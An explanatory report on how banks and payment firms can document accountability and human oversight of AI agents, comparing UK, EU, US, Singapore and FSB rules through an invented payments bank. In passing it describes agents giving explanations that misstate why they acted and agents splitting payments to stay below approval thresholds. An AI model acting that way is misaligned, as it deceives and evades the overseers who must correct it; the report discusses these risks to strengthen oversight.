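# Accountability for AI agents in financial operations and the evidence that human oversight worked

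## AI agents, operational resilience and the problem of accountability

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through connected tools, such as a payment system. Banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms have begun to give agents work that staff or ordinary software used to do, including work on the systems that move money. When an agent makes a mistake in those systems, customers and regulators will ask what went wrong, who was responsible for the agent, whether a person was overseeing it at the time, and whether that person could have stopped it. Accountability here means being able to answer these questions with evidence, which a firm may be unable to do even if it has policies, committees and a review team.

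### Rules, advisers and agents

Suppose a customer orders a payment and the bank's systems reject it because the code for the receiving bank is wrong. A fixed automated rule can correct some of these errors, for example by removing a space from the code. Somebody wrote the rule in advance, anyone can read it, and it does the same thing every time. A model that only advises might compare the payment with the customer's earlier ones and suggest the likely code, but no money moves until a clerk reads the suggestion and acts. An agent with the goal of clearing the payment might look up the customer's history, query a directory of bank codes, infer that the customer swapped two digits, correct them and release the money. Nobody specified those steps in advance, and the agent may choose different ones for the next payment.

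Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, name three traits that distinguish agents from models that answer prompts: they work out their own approach to a goal, they connect to tools, data and other agents, and they operate with little or no supervision. Systems can have each trait to different degrees, so the boundary is unclear. It helps to consider the whole installation as well as the model. Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, does this in *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), where it considers what a system can access, what authority it holds and which critical operations it can affect. A model that can only display advice on a clerk's screen becomes an agent when it is given credentials for the payment system. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) draws a similar line. According to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need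 a licence*, the FCA's concern begins when an agent goes beyond giving information to moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions.

Firms have supervised automated systems for decades, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, argues that the existing regimes rest on three assumptions that hold less well for agents. The first is that the logic behind a decision is written down. An agent can explain its action, but the explanation may misstate why it acted. The second is that the system's state is the firm's own books, which staff reconcile every day. An agent may also keep a memory that carries over between sessions and shapes later actions, and an error in that memory can persist without triggering any risk control. The third is that a tested version does the same thing with the same inputs until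 somebody makes a controlled change. An agent may make different decisions given identical inputs, and a supplier that hosts the model may update it, so that the firm no longer runs the version it tested. The evidence comes from trading, but a payments agent with a memory and a hosted model has the same weaknesses.

### Operational resilience and the three lines of defence

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption while it keeps essential services running. For example, an employer may pay wages through its bank on the last Friday of the month. If the bank's payment system fails for twenty minutes, hardly anyone notices. If it fails until the evening, some people cannot pay for their shopping, and if it fails until Monday, rent payments start to bounce. Sending payments is therefore what the UK rules call an important business service, one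 whose disruption could seriously harm customers, markets or the firm. (The EU term is "critical or important functions".) The bank must set an impact tolerance for the service, which is the most disruption it considers tolerable, usually expressed as a length of time. This differs from a reliability target because the bank assumes that the service will fail one day and plans to restore it before the limit.

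An agent can threaten such a service by mishandling payments, or by becoming so much a part of the service that switching it off also causes disruption. The DFSA paper uses the term "trusted recovery" for restoring operations with confidence in the identities, data and transaction records behind them. If an agent has been altering payments for an hour, restarting the service is not enough, because the bank cannot have that confidence until it knows which payments were right. Central bankers now treat the matter as more than a problem for individual firms. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, refers to recent incidents that illustrate how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them, and describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability.

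Inside a firm, three groups share the work of controlling these risks, known in the industry as the three lines of defence. The first is the business itself, such as the payments team, which runs the activity, owns its risks and operates the controls. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the business without running the activity. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and stays independent of them. Ren and colleagues map the life of an agent onto this arrangement. The business builds and tests the agent, risk staff validate it independently, both share the monitoring, and audit and outside supervisors examine it after the fact. When they sorted the research on trading agents in this way, they found plenty on the quality of data and signals but almost nothing on audit, incident review or examination by a supervisor, where people who did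 not build the agent have to find out what it did.

### What firms use agents for now

The best recent figures come from the fourth joint AI survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the main results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Agents were mostly used in a supporting role, though firms could report several types of use. Some 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and finish actions with limited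 human involvement as they did so.

Tools for office productivity and writing software were the most common. Automated communication with customers stood at 16%, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for the most sensitive activities, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. The large trading houses JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying *Financial Times* reporting.

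The 2% is a share of firms, not of actions, so a bank whose single agent tidies a few records counts as much as one whose agents touch every payment. A firm whose agent releases thousands of payments a day under a rulebook, with nobody looking at most of them, could well be in the 46% whose agents act "within predefined rules". Firms can therefore report low autonomy even when no person sees a great many of their agents' actions. The sample is also small, and the firms reported on themselves. The two authorities present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a full assessment of the sector.

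Announcements need even more discounting. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" because the industry has no clear definition of it. Some deployments are certainly real. techUK, a trade body, insists in *Agents of Change* (2026) that its cases, including agents that detect fraud during calls to contact centres, are live systems rather than pilots, though a trade body has reasons to pick successes. Other well-known banks are at an earlier stage. Goss and colleagues describe Wells Fargo as working with Google to develop custom agents, and PNC, another American bank, as using agents to build a mobile app faster, a much more limited use than letting an agent release a customer's money. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists agentic payments, in which an agent starts or manages the transaction, among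 "emerging" uses.

The British survey is less comforting about how well firms control the AI they have already deployed. While 94% of full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and only around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. According to the 凤凰网 article, only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

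A survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, not only those in finance, by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics suggests a similar imbalance. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material decisions, while 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. EY sells advice on such controls, so the 6% figure warrants some caution.

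### Responsible, but unable to show who was watching

Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance when they use AI agents, whether the firm built the system or bought it from a supplier. The FCA set out this position in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in November 2026, as Albu reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026).

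A bank may find it hard to show what its staff did to oversee an agent. For example, an agent might wrongly "correct" an account number and send a customer's money to a stranger. The bank's log holds a time, a payment reference and the word "approved" beside a reviewer's name. This entry proves that a person or a script entered an approval, but not that the reviewer opened the case, saw that the agent had changed the number, had the time and knowledge to question the change, or had a working way to refuse it. If the agent released the payment without referring it to anyone, the log may not contain a name.

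Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including the inputs, the tools the agent used, the outputs and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything the test requires. Of the ten kinds of evidence they looked for, researchers most often recorded the agent's own reasoning, which Ren and colleagues regard as a claim to check rather than a record. Human intervention ranked eighth. These findings concern research prototypes, and a bank's logs may well be better. But reconstructing a decision is harder when several agents work together. On one benchmark that the survey cites, the best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of failed runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

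Goss and colleagues argue that requiring a person to approve every step could defeat the purpose of using an agent, and they warn that staff facing high volumes may end up rubber-stamping its output. They also describe how a group of agents can settle into a path that stays below approval thresholds even though each step complies with policy. For instance, if every payment above £10,000 needs a signature, a system that has to clear its queue quickly might start splitting larger payments into smaller ones. Each reviewer would then have done the job correctly, but none would have seen that large payments were going through without a signature.

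A firm has an accountability gap when it cannot show that any one person had both the duty to answer for an outcome and the means to prevent it. The gap remains even if one person had the duty and another had the means. For example, a head of payments may have to answer for a transfer but have no practical way to catch it because an agent completes it in three seconds. An engineer on shift may be able to cut off the agent's access, but nobody asked the engineer to monitor it.

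A governance gap is a required control or assignment that someone can show is missing, badly designed, not operating or without evidence. It can exist before anything goes wrong. If the register still names a departed manager as the agent's owner, the bank has a governance gap even on a day when every payment is correct. A harmful payment can also go out when there is no governance gap. Every required control may have worked as designed and left its evidence, yet no person was in a position to stop the payment because nothing required anyone to be. A firm that confuses these two problems may conclude that somebody must have been accountable because all its controls were in order, or may look for a broken control when the fault lies in how much it allowed the agent to do alone.

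### An invented bank

The following example uses a hypothetical bank with invented figures to make the arithmetic of oversight easier to follow.

The bank uses an agent to repair and release outgoing payments that are stuck, usually because a detail is missing or wrong. The agent processes 20 payments a minute, or 12,000 in a ten-hour day. The average payment is £4,000, so it handles about £48 million a day, or £80,000 a minute. It refers one payment in ten, or 1,200 a day, to a team of six reviewers, who decide whether the payment should go. The other 10,800 leave the bank without anyone looking at them first.

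Each reviewer works seven hours a day and would receive 200 referrals a day if they were shared evenly. That leaves two minutes and six seconds for each payment, with no allowance for breaks, calls or difficult cases.

The bank has set its impact tolerance for outgoing payments at four hours, which gives it a reason not to stop the agent at the first sign of trouble. If the agent is making a systematic error, each minute's delay in stopping it releases another £80,000 in payments that may be wrong. But if the bank stops the agent without a replacement, payments build up at the same rate of 20 a minute, and by the four-hour limit 4,800 of them, worth £19.2 million, are waiting.

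## What regulators require firms to be able to show

Several sets of rules apply to the invented bank's payment agent, but almost none mention AI agents. The bank has to work out from general rules on management, technology and record-keeping what it would need to produce if a supervisor asked about one bad payment. The texts differ in legal force. A supervisor can fine a firm for breaking a rule. Guidance and supervisory statements set out how a supervisor interprets the rules, and a firm that departs from that interpretation should be ready to justify its approach. Reviews and consultation papers are not binding, but they often indicate what supervisors will ask about next.

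### Senior managers and reasonable steps in the UK

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a firm must get a regulator's approval for the people in its most senior roles and give each of them a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. Banks, insurers and larger firms of other kinds must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) describes the principle that named individuals are responsible for regulated activities and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

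Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, a regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a requirement, the manager was responsible for managing the activity concerned, and the manager did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of a person in that position to prevent or end the breach. The regulator must prove this, so a bad payment alone is not enough for it to act against the manager.

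Suppose the invented bank's agent sends £4,000 to a stranger. The head of payments would want to show who decided that the agent could release nine payments in ten without review, what test results they saw before agreeing, what reports reached them afterwards, and what they did when a report looked wrong. Most of that evidence has to exist before the bad payment is made. They would not have to show that they had looked at the payment itself, since nobody can look at 12,000 a day.

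A conduct rule for senior managers requires them to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee that person effectively. Its drafters had people in mind, so a manager who lets an agent release payments would be wise to treat this as a delegation to the staff member who runs the agent, and to make sure that person knows about the delegation.

In its note *Mills Review*, the accounting firm Grant Thornton advises that most senior managers, if not all, will have some duty to oversee AI, and that their statements of responsibilities must set out this duty clearly. A statement that makes someone responsible for "payment operations" probably covers an AI agent already, but it is weak evidence that anyone took charge of the agent, because it would read the same if nobody had thought about it. The law firm HSF Kramer wants firms to have evidence of how senior managers take reasonable steps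 and exercise accountability, which a statement of responsibilities cannot provide.

The regime does not cover companies that hold only a payment or electronic money licence, even though they might use a payments agent. The operational resilience rules do apply to them. The government is also trimming the regime. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*, ministers and regulators want to halve the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability robust. *Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026), a client note from April, covers the first set of changes and describes the timing of the second, which needs legislation, as unclear. Firms have no reason to delay their records on agents while they wait.

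### Keeping the service within its tolerance

The FCA's operational resilience rules are in chapter 15A of its sourcebook on systems and controls, as Buzzacott's *The FCA’s approach to AI* notes. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has parallel rules, and both sets are binding. A firm must identify its important business services, set an impact tolerance for each, and map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs. It must then test whether it could stay within each tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in such scenarios. The main record is a written self-assessment, which the board must approve and regularly review.

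For the invented bank, the map of the outgoing payments service should include the agent, the company that hosts its model and the directory of bank codes it consults. At least one test should assume that the agent has been altering payments for an hour before anyone notices. The bank would then need to show that it could find the wrong payments and restore the service within four hours. The law firm TLT recommends this sort of exercise in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, saying that firms should identify the AI suppliers they critically depend on and test whether their tolerances hold when the AI fails.

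The two UK regimes call for different evidence, so a firm that has satisfied one may have made no progress on the other. A good self-assessment is evidence that the service would continue if the agent failed, but not that a person was watching when the agent sent £4,000 to a stranger. A bank may also have excellent records of who approved what but no idea how it would process payments without the agent.

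Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must also consider the PRA's principles for managing model risk, meaning the risk of loss from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. In a supervisory statement, the PRA says it expects these banks to keep an inventory of models, have independent staff validate them, and make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the statement among the most acute areas of uncertainty for firms, because it predates the widespread use of generative AI and does not explicitly address all the risks. A bank could therefore validate the model inside its payment agent but leave out the agent's access to the payment system, which creates most of the danger.

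### The Treasury Committee's criticism and the Bank's reply

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the UK authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have about AI that might cause harm. It also wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision as "critical third parties".

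The Bank rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter of 1 April from its deputy governor for financial stability. The letter defended the existing rules as flexible and focused on outcomes, and reported that the industry had welcomed this approach. When the Bank and the FCA consulted firms on AI in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to using it safely, though some thought that live guidance or examples of best practice would help. The letter lists work done since then, including the model risk principles, roundtables with firms, and a public-private consortium that studies AI risks. On stress tests, the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational exercises.

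Breeden is more convincing than the Committee on the narrow charge of idleness. But most of the work described in the letter is watching, discussing and analysing, and the Committee's complaint was partly that firms did not know what supervisors expected of them. Breeden said less about that, which is largely a matter for the FCA. The letter also gives some support to the Committee's impatience. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, found that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk, but it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

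By the date of the letter, the Treasury had not designated any critical third parties. The new regime is meant to protect the financial system from a supplier's failure, and a bank would remain responsible for what its own agent did even if the supplier were designated. The letter also mentions a voluntary Shared Responsibility Model from a group of authorities and firms, which may be of more practical use. It provides an agreed starting point for dividing security work between an AI supplier and its customer.

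### The Mills Review's five roles

The FCA's board asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change financial services for consumers by 2030. According to FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), the resulting report came out on 6 July and made seven recommendations to the board. It binds neither the board nor firms. Its most useful contribution to the question of oversight is a scale of five roles that a person can play beside an AI system. Applied to the stuck payment, they look like this:

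- **Operator:** the clerk repairs the payment and asks an AI tool for help when needed.
- **Collaborator:** the clerk and the AI plan the repair and carry it out together.
- **Consultant:** the AI takes the lead, compares possible repairs and recommends one, while the clerk gives guidance.
- **Approver:** the AI prepares the repaired payment and the clerk authorises it.
- **Observer:** the AI repairs and releases payments while the clerk monitors.

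The Review found the Senior Managers Regime robust while people act as operators, collaborators or consultants. According to TLT, the Review expects problems when people become approvers or observers. The systems are then more opaque and their behaviour may drift over time, so the regulator may be unable to identify who was in practice responsible for an outcome. This is close to the accountability gap described in the previous section.

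Oversight is harder to show for approvers than for operators, even though an approver leaves a signature and an operator may leave no record. The operator did the work and can usually explain it, while the approver may know only the case the AI prepared, which often includes the AI's own account of why the repair is right.

Law firms describe the last role, the observer, slightly differently. In Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the observer monitors an AI that "executes approved actions". In TLT's summary, the observer's AI acts continuously within agreed limits. The difference affects what a firm needs to show about a payment. The firm can look for an approval if somebody approved the individual action, but if somebody approved only the limits, it has to show who set them, on what evidence, and whether the payment fell inside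 them.

The invented bank's reviewers are approvers for the 1,200 payments a day that the agent refers to them and at best observers for the other 10,800. TLT advises firms to map where each of their AI systems falls on the scale, but one label for the whole agent would misdescribe a large part of its work. It makes more sense to label each type of action.

TLT also advises that it will no longer be enough for a firm to say that a person remains "in the loop". It recommends that the firm document what it expects the person to do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how their challenges are recorded and how they escalate a problem. This list is a lawyer's reading of where supervision is heading and no rule contains it, but its items are still good headings for a procedure.

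The Review drew on feedback from firms and consumer groups, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups and a comparison with other countries. These are sensible ways to find out what people expect and worry about, but they do not measure how often an approver catches a wrong payment. The Review's finding about approvers and observers is therefore an informed judgement about where the regime will come under strain. The Review also concerns retail services, so a bank that wants to apply its five roles to payments between large companies has to extend them itself.

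### Are the existing rules clear enough?

The Review did not call for AI-specific regulation. Freshfields' *The Mills Review* (2026) reports that it found the current framework a strong foundation, but that several regimes, including those for operational resilience and senior managers, are likely to come under increasing pressure. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, respondents did not want rule changes for AI either, but it remained unclear how a senior manager's reasonable steps obligation applies. The Review recommended clearer guidance on that obligation.

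On 19 October, the FCA followed with *AI in financial services* (2026), a paper on good and poor practice. Its examples come from the FCA's supervision, its contacts with industry and its schemes for helping firms test AI. An analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), divides the paper into three areas: the treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA is also concerned about firms relying too heavily on their suppliers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. The paper helps firms apply the existing rules and adds no new ones, but Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to have evidence ready. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, some lawyers go further and warn of enforcement over failings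 that the FCA detected at more than 200 companies. Their prediction is uncertain, and they sell advice on avoiding enforcement.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (18 November 2026) that the paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects and that AI exposes a gap in the accountability of senior managers.

In the FCA's defence, it has consistently refused to write prescriptive rules for AI, as Rundle's own firm recorded in BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), and the industry has mostly supported it. A standard of reasonableness also has to depend on the facts, because what is reasonable for an agent that tidies address records would be reckless for one that releases payments. A detailed checklist would quickly become outdated. Examples of what supervisors liked and disliked give a firm something to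 compare itself with, even if following them doesn't guarantee protection.

Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone did not share Rundle's disappointment. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, he called the findings a timely reminder that firms need clear accountability and proper controls. This does not really answer Rundle, because a firm can agree that it needs proper controls and still not know when it has enough of them.

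Six days after Rundle's article, the FCA published its page on agentic AI. The page says that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, which was already familiar, and Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) presented it as a reminder. The more useful part, as Albu reports it, is that a firm should be able to demonstrate that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and what controls it needs to manage those risks in real time and in stress situations. A monthly report on wrong payments would not meet the real-time requirement at the invented bank, because the agent releases £80,000 a minute.

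The page also covers customers' agents. A bank needs to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and how to establish what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also needs to decide whether to accept payment instructions from an agent at all. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's separate guidance for consumers mentions approving each transaction and letting the agent act within set limits as ways of granting authority. If a customer's agent instructs the bank's agent and the money goes to the wrong place, the bank may need records of the authority given to each agent to explain what happened.

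Rundle seems to be right on the main point, although "little light" is a bit harsh given the November page. The existing rules are clear about who answers for an agent but much less clear about how much oversight is enough. A head of payments cannot tell from the FCA's general expectations whether it is reasonable to refer one payment in ten, or to give a reviewer two minutes for each. Further clarification may come. The law firm A&O Shearman expects some in its *Report issued by the Mills Review*, with the regime itself unchanged. For now, a firm has no official figure to cite, so its best protection is a dated record of why it chose its own and what would make it change its mind.

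### The EU's resilience law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to banks, insurers, investment firms and payment firms since 17 January 2025. It is binding and covers all information and communication technology (ICT). It has no separate rules for AI, but an AI agent is software the firm uses, so the ordinary duties apply to it.

DORA places ultimate responsibility for ICT risk on the management body, usually the board. Its members must define, approve and oversee the arrangements for managing that risk, set clear roles for the staff involved and keep their own knowledge up to date. The British approach instead makes an individual manager answer for a particular area. A European bank can show that its board approved the framework without being able to name the person who answers for the payment agent. It may name one, and the duty to set clear roles favours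 doing so, but DORA does not require a British-style statement of responsibilities.

Under DORA, a firm must keep a documented framework for managing ICT risk and review it at least once a year, with lighter duties for the smallest firms. It must also identify the business functions that depend on technology, the assets that support them and the links between those assets. Changes to ICT systems must be recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled way, a duty especially relevant to agents that maintain systems as well as those that move money. An agent that alters a setting in a bank's payment system is making such a change. If it can do so without going through the bank's change process, the bank has a compliance problem even if the alteration was an improvement.

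DORA requires firms to keep a register of all their contracts for ICT services and to mark those that support critical or important functions. Supervisors can ask for the register at any time. An external company that hosts the agent's model should appear in it, but the firm remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations. The register helps establish accountability by showing which suppliers the firm depends on, but it does not record the agent's individual actions.

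### The AI Act and the agents it leaves out

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal description of human oversight in any of the regimes considered here. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
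- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the records already required by financial services law. A bank that builds and uses its own high-risk system must meet the requirements of both articles.

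These articles are binding but do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026, but the EU's amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027.

A bigger limitation is that they apply only to high-risk systems. In finance, the list mainly covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It reflects concern for people who might be unfairly refused a loan or insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are expressly excluded from the credit category. An agent that repairs payments, reconciles accounts or restarts a failed server is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, however much money it handles.

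A firm has to check the steps its agent takes to reach its goal. Agents choose these steps themselves, so a classification based only on the tool's original purpose can become out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose a bank deploys an agent to chase late loan repayments, and the agent begins to assess whether each borrower could afford new credit. If the bank then uses those assessments in its lending decisions, its operational tool may have become a high-risk one.

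A firm whose system is not on the high-risk list may still want to use Article 14 as a voluntary specification. Its five abilities cover much of what a person needs to intervene, including awareness that reviewers can trust the machine too much. They don't address how much time the person has to act, though, and a stop button is little use when a payment takes three seconds.

### Brokers and banks in the United States

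FINRA, which supervises American brokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), discussed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. It is concerned that agents may act without human validation or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their multi-step reasoning may make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, track its actions and decisions, restrict its behaviour and decide where a person should be involved. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing supervision rule requires brokers to have written procedures and to designate a qualified person to supervise each type of business. If an agent works in one of those businesses, the firm should be able to show how the designated person supervises the agent's work.

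SEC Rule 17a-4 is binding and governs how brokers preserve records. They must keep many types of records for three or six years, depending on the type. A broker that keeps them electronically must either store them in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete audit trail from which it can recreate the original of any altered or deleted record. The audit trail must include every change, its date and time and, where applicable, the identity of the individual who made it.

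Rule 17a-4 protects the integrity of records, which would be a great help in investigating an agent, but only for records the firm has to keep. The SEC's lists of required records cover things such as orders, confirmations and business communications, but have no separate item for what a reviewer looked at before approving an agent's action. A broker can therefore preserve the word "approved" for years and still have no evidence that anyone opened the case. It is up to the firm to make sure its records contain useful evidence.

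The model risk guidance that US federal banking agencies revised in April 2026, replacing a text from 2011, does not cover AI agents. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI, saying the technology is new and changing rapidly. Oddly, banks therefore have detailed supervisory guidance for a simple credit model but not for an agent that can act on its own. They still need controls on agents because they must operate safely and soundly and manage their suppliers. But a bank cannot cite compliance with the revised guidance as evidence that it governs its payment agent properly.

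### Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on proposed guidelines for AI risk management from November 2025 to the end of January 2026. The proposals explicitly cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls throughout the AI's life, including human oversight. They would have twelve months to adapt after the authority issued the final version. The authority's guidelines are not legally binding, but it considers them when it assesses a firm. A firm operating in Singapore should check whether the guidelines have been finalised before it relies on the draft.

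The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices for financial institutions' use of AI. Freshfields' *AI in financial services* (2026) highlights several that directly concern agents, including kill switches, identifiers for individual agents and human approval. Identifiers would let the invented bank tell from its logs which agent changed an account number, which it cannot do if several agents share one set of credentials. The Board planned to publish its final report in October 2026. Its recommendations are not binding until a national authority adopts them.

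In general, the texts that cover agents in the most detail have the least legal force, and the binding rules mostly predate agents. The AI Act's oversight articles are a partial exception, but they cover few operational agents. A firm therefore has to take its duties from the binding rules and look to the less binding texts for ideas on how to meet them.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the firm should be able to show | Who must show it | Main record | Is it binding? |
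|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime | The responsible manager took reasonable steps to prevent or end a breach | The firm and the senior manager | Statement of responsibilities, responsibilities map where required, evidence of decisions and follow-up | Yes |
| UK operational resilience rules | Important business services can stay within their impact tolerances | The firm, with board approval | Map of each service, scenario tests, written self-assessment | Yes |
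| PRA model risk principles | The bank knows, validates and monitors its models | Banks that use their own capital models, and a responsible senior manager | Model inventory, validation reports | No, a supervisory expectation |
| Mills Review | Nothing directly, though it points to evidence of control when people approve or observe | Nobody; it advises the FCA's board | None prescribed | No |
| FCA good and poor practice paper, October 2026 | How the firm applies existing rules to its AI | Regulated firms | No set form | No, but the underlying rules are |
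| FCA agentic AI page, November 2026 | It understands its agents' autonomy and risks, and the controls needed in real time and under stress | The firm and its senior managers | No set form | No, but the underlying rules are |
| EU DORA | The board oversees ICT risk, and the firm controls system changes and knows its suppliers | The firm and its management body | Risk framework, asset and change records, supplier register | Yes |
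| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Competent people can oversee, override and stop a high-risk system | Provider for design, deployer for use | Technical documentation, automatic logs, assignment of oversight staff | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses; most operational agents fall outside |
| FINRA 2026 oversight report | How the firm supervises, tracks and restricts its agents | Brokers | Written supervisory procedures, logs of agents' actions | No, but the supervision rule is |
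| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Required records are complete, and any alteration is traceable | Brokers | Unalterable storage or a full audit trail | Yes |
| US bank model risk guidance, 2026 | Nothing specific to agents, which are outside its scope | Banks, for the models it covers | Model documentation and validation | No |
| Singapore's proposed AI guidelines | The firm has identified its AI, assessed the risks and applied controls | The firm, its board and senior managers | AI inventory, risk assessments | No |
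| Financial Stability Board sound practices (June 2026 draft) | The firm can identify and stop agents, and has people approve actions where needed | Financial institutions, if national authorities adopt the practices | Agent identifiers, records of approval | No |

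## Documenting who answers for each agent

Documenting accountability starts with a single list of every agent that can act in the firm's systems, including agents that suppliers run and agents still on trial that already work with live data. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study of how EU legislation applies to companies that provide agents, concludes that a provider's first task is to list its agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Sorting agents by technical design helps much less, because most are language models that call tools. An agent that pays invoices and one that screens job applicants may run on the same model but face quite different rules. A bank that uses agents but doesn't provide them needs the same list to know which of its services each agent could damage.

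### What to record about each agent

The bank can fill in each entry in this order:

1. **Purpose.** State the goal precisely enough to show when the agent has gone beyond it. "Repair and release outgoing payments that the system has rejected" does this, but "support payment operations" does not.
2. **Permissions.** List the actions the agent may take, with any limits on amounts, customers or hours. Record separately what its credentials would technically allow.
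3. **Tools.** List every system the agent can read or change, and every other agent it can call.
4. **Model version.** Give the exact version, the date it went live, and the instructions and settings it runs with.
5. **Supplier.** Name the company that hosts the model and the suppliers of other parts, with the contract numbers.
6. **Business services.** List each important business service the agent can affect, including indirectly.
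7. **Accountable senior manager.** Give one name.
8. **Daily owner.** Give one name, with a deputy for absences.
9. **People who may change or stop the agent.** Give names and working hours, and say which of the two each person may do.

An agent's entry should show both what the agent is allowed to do and what its credentials let it do, because the difference is easy to overlook. The invented bank might allow its agent to release payments of up to £10,000, while the agent's credentials let it release any amount. The limit then exists only in the agent's instructions, which the agent may misread or an attacker may override.

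The bank has to track more than the model. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), industry members recommended governing the whole AI system, because most uses involve several connected models and components, and models can change independently of the rest. This is the members' view, not official policy. For the payment agent, a new version of the bank-code directory could matter as much as a new model. The bank should keep old versions of each entry, since anyone investigating a payment from March needs to know what the agent consisted of at that time.

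Linking each agent to the business services it affects also takes some thought, because the effect can be indirect. An agent that restarts failed servers does not process payments, but it can stop the payments service by restarting the wrong server.

### Choosing the senior manager and the daily owner

The UK authorities have told Parliament that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI, so each firm has to decide who answers for each agent. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the chief operations officer normally answers for technology and the chief risk officer for the overall management of risk controls, but the head of a business area is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to either of them.

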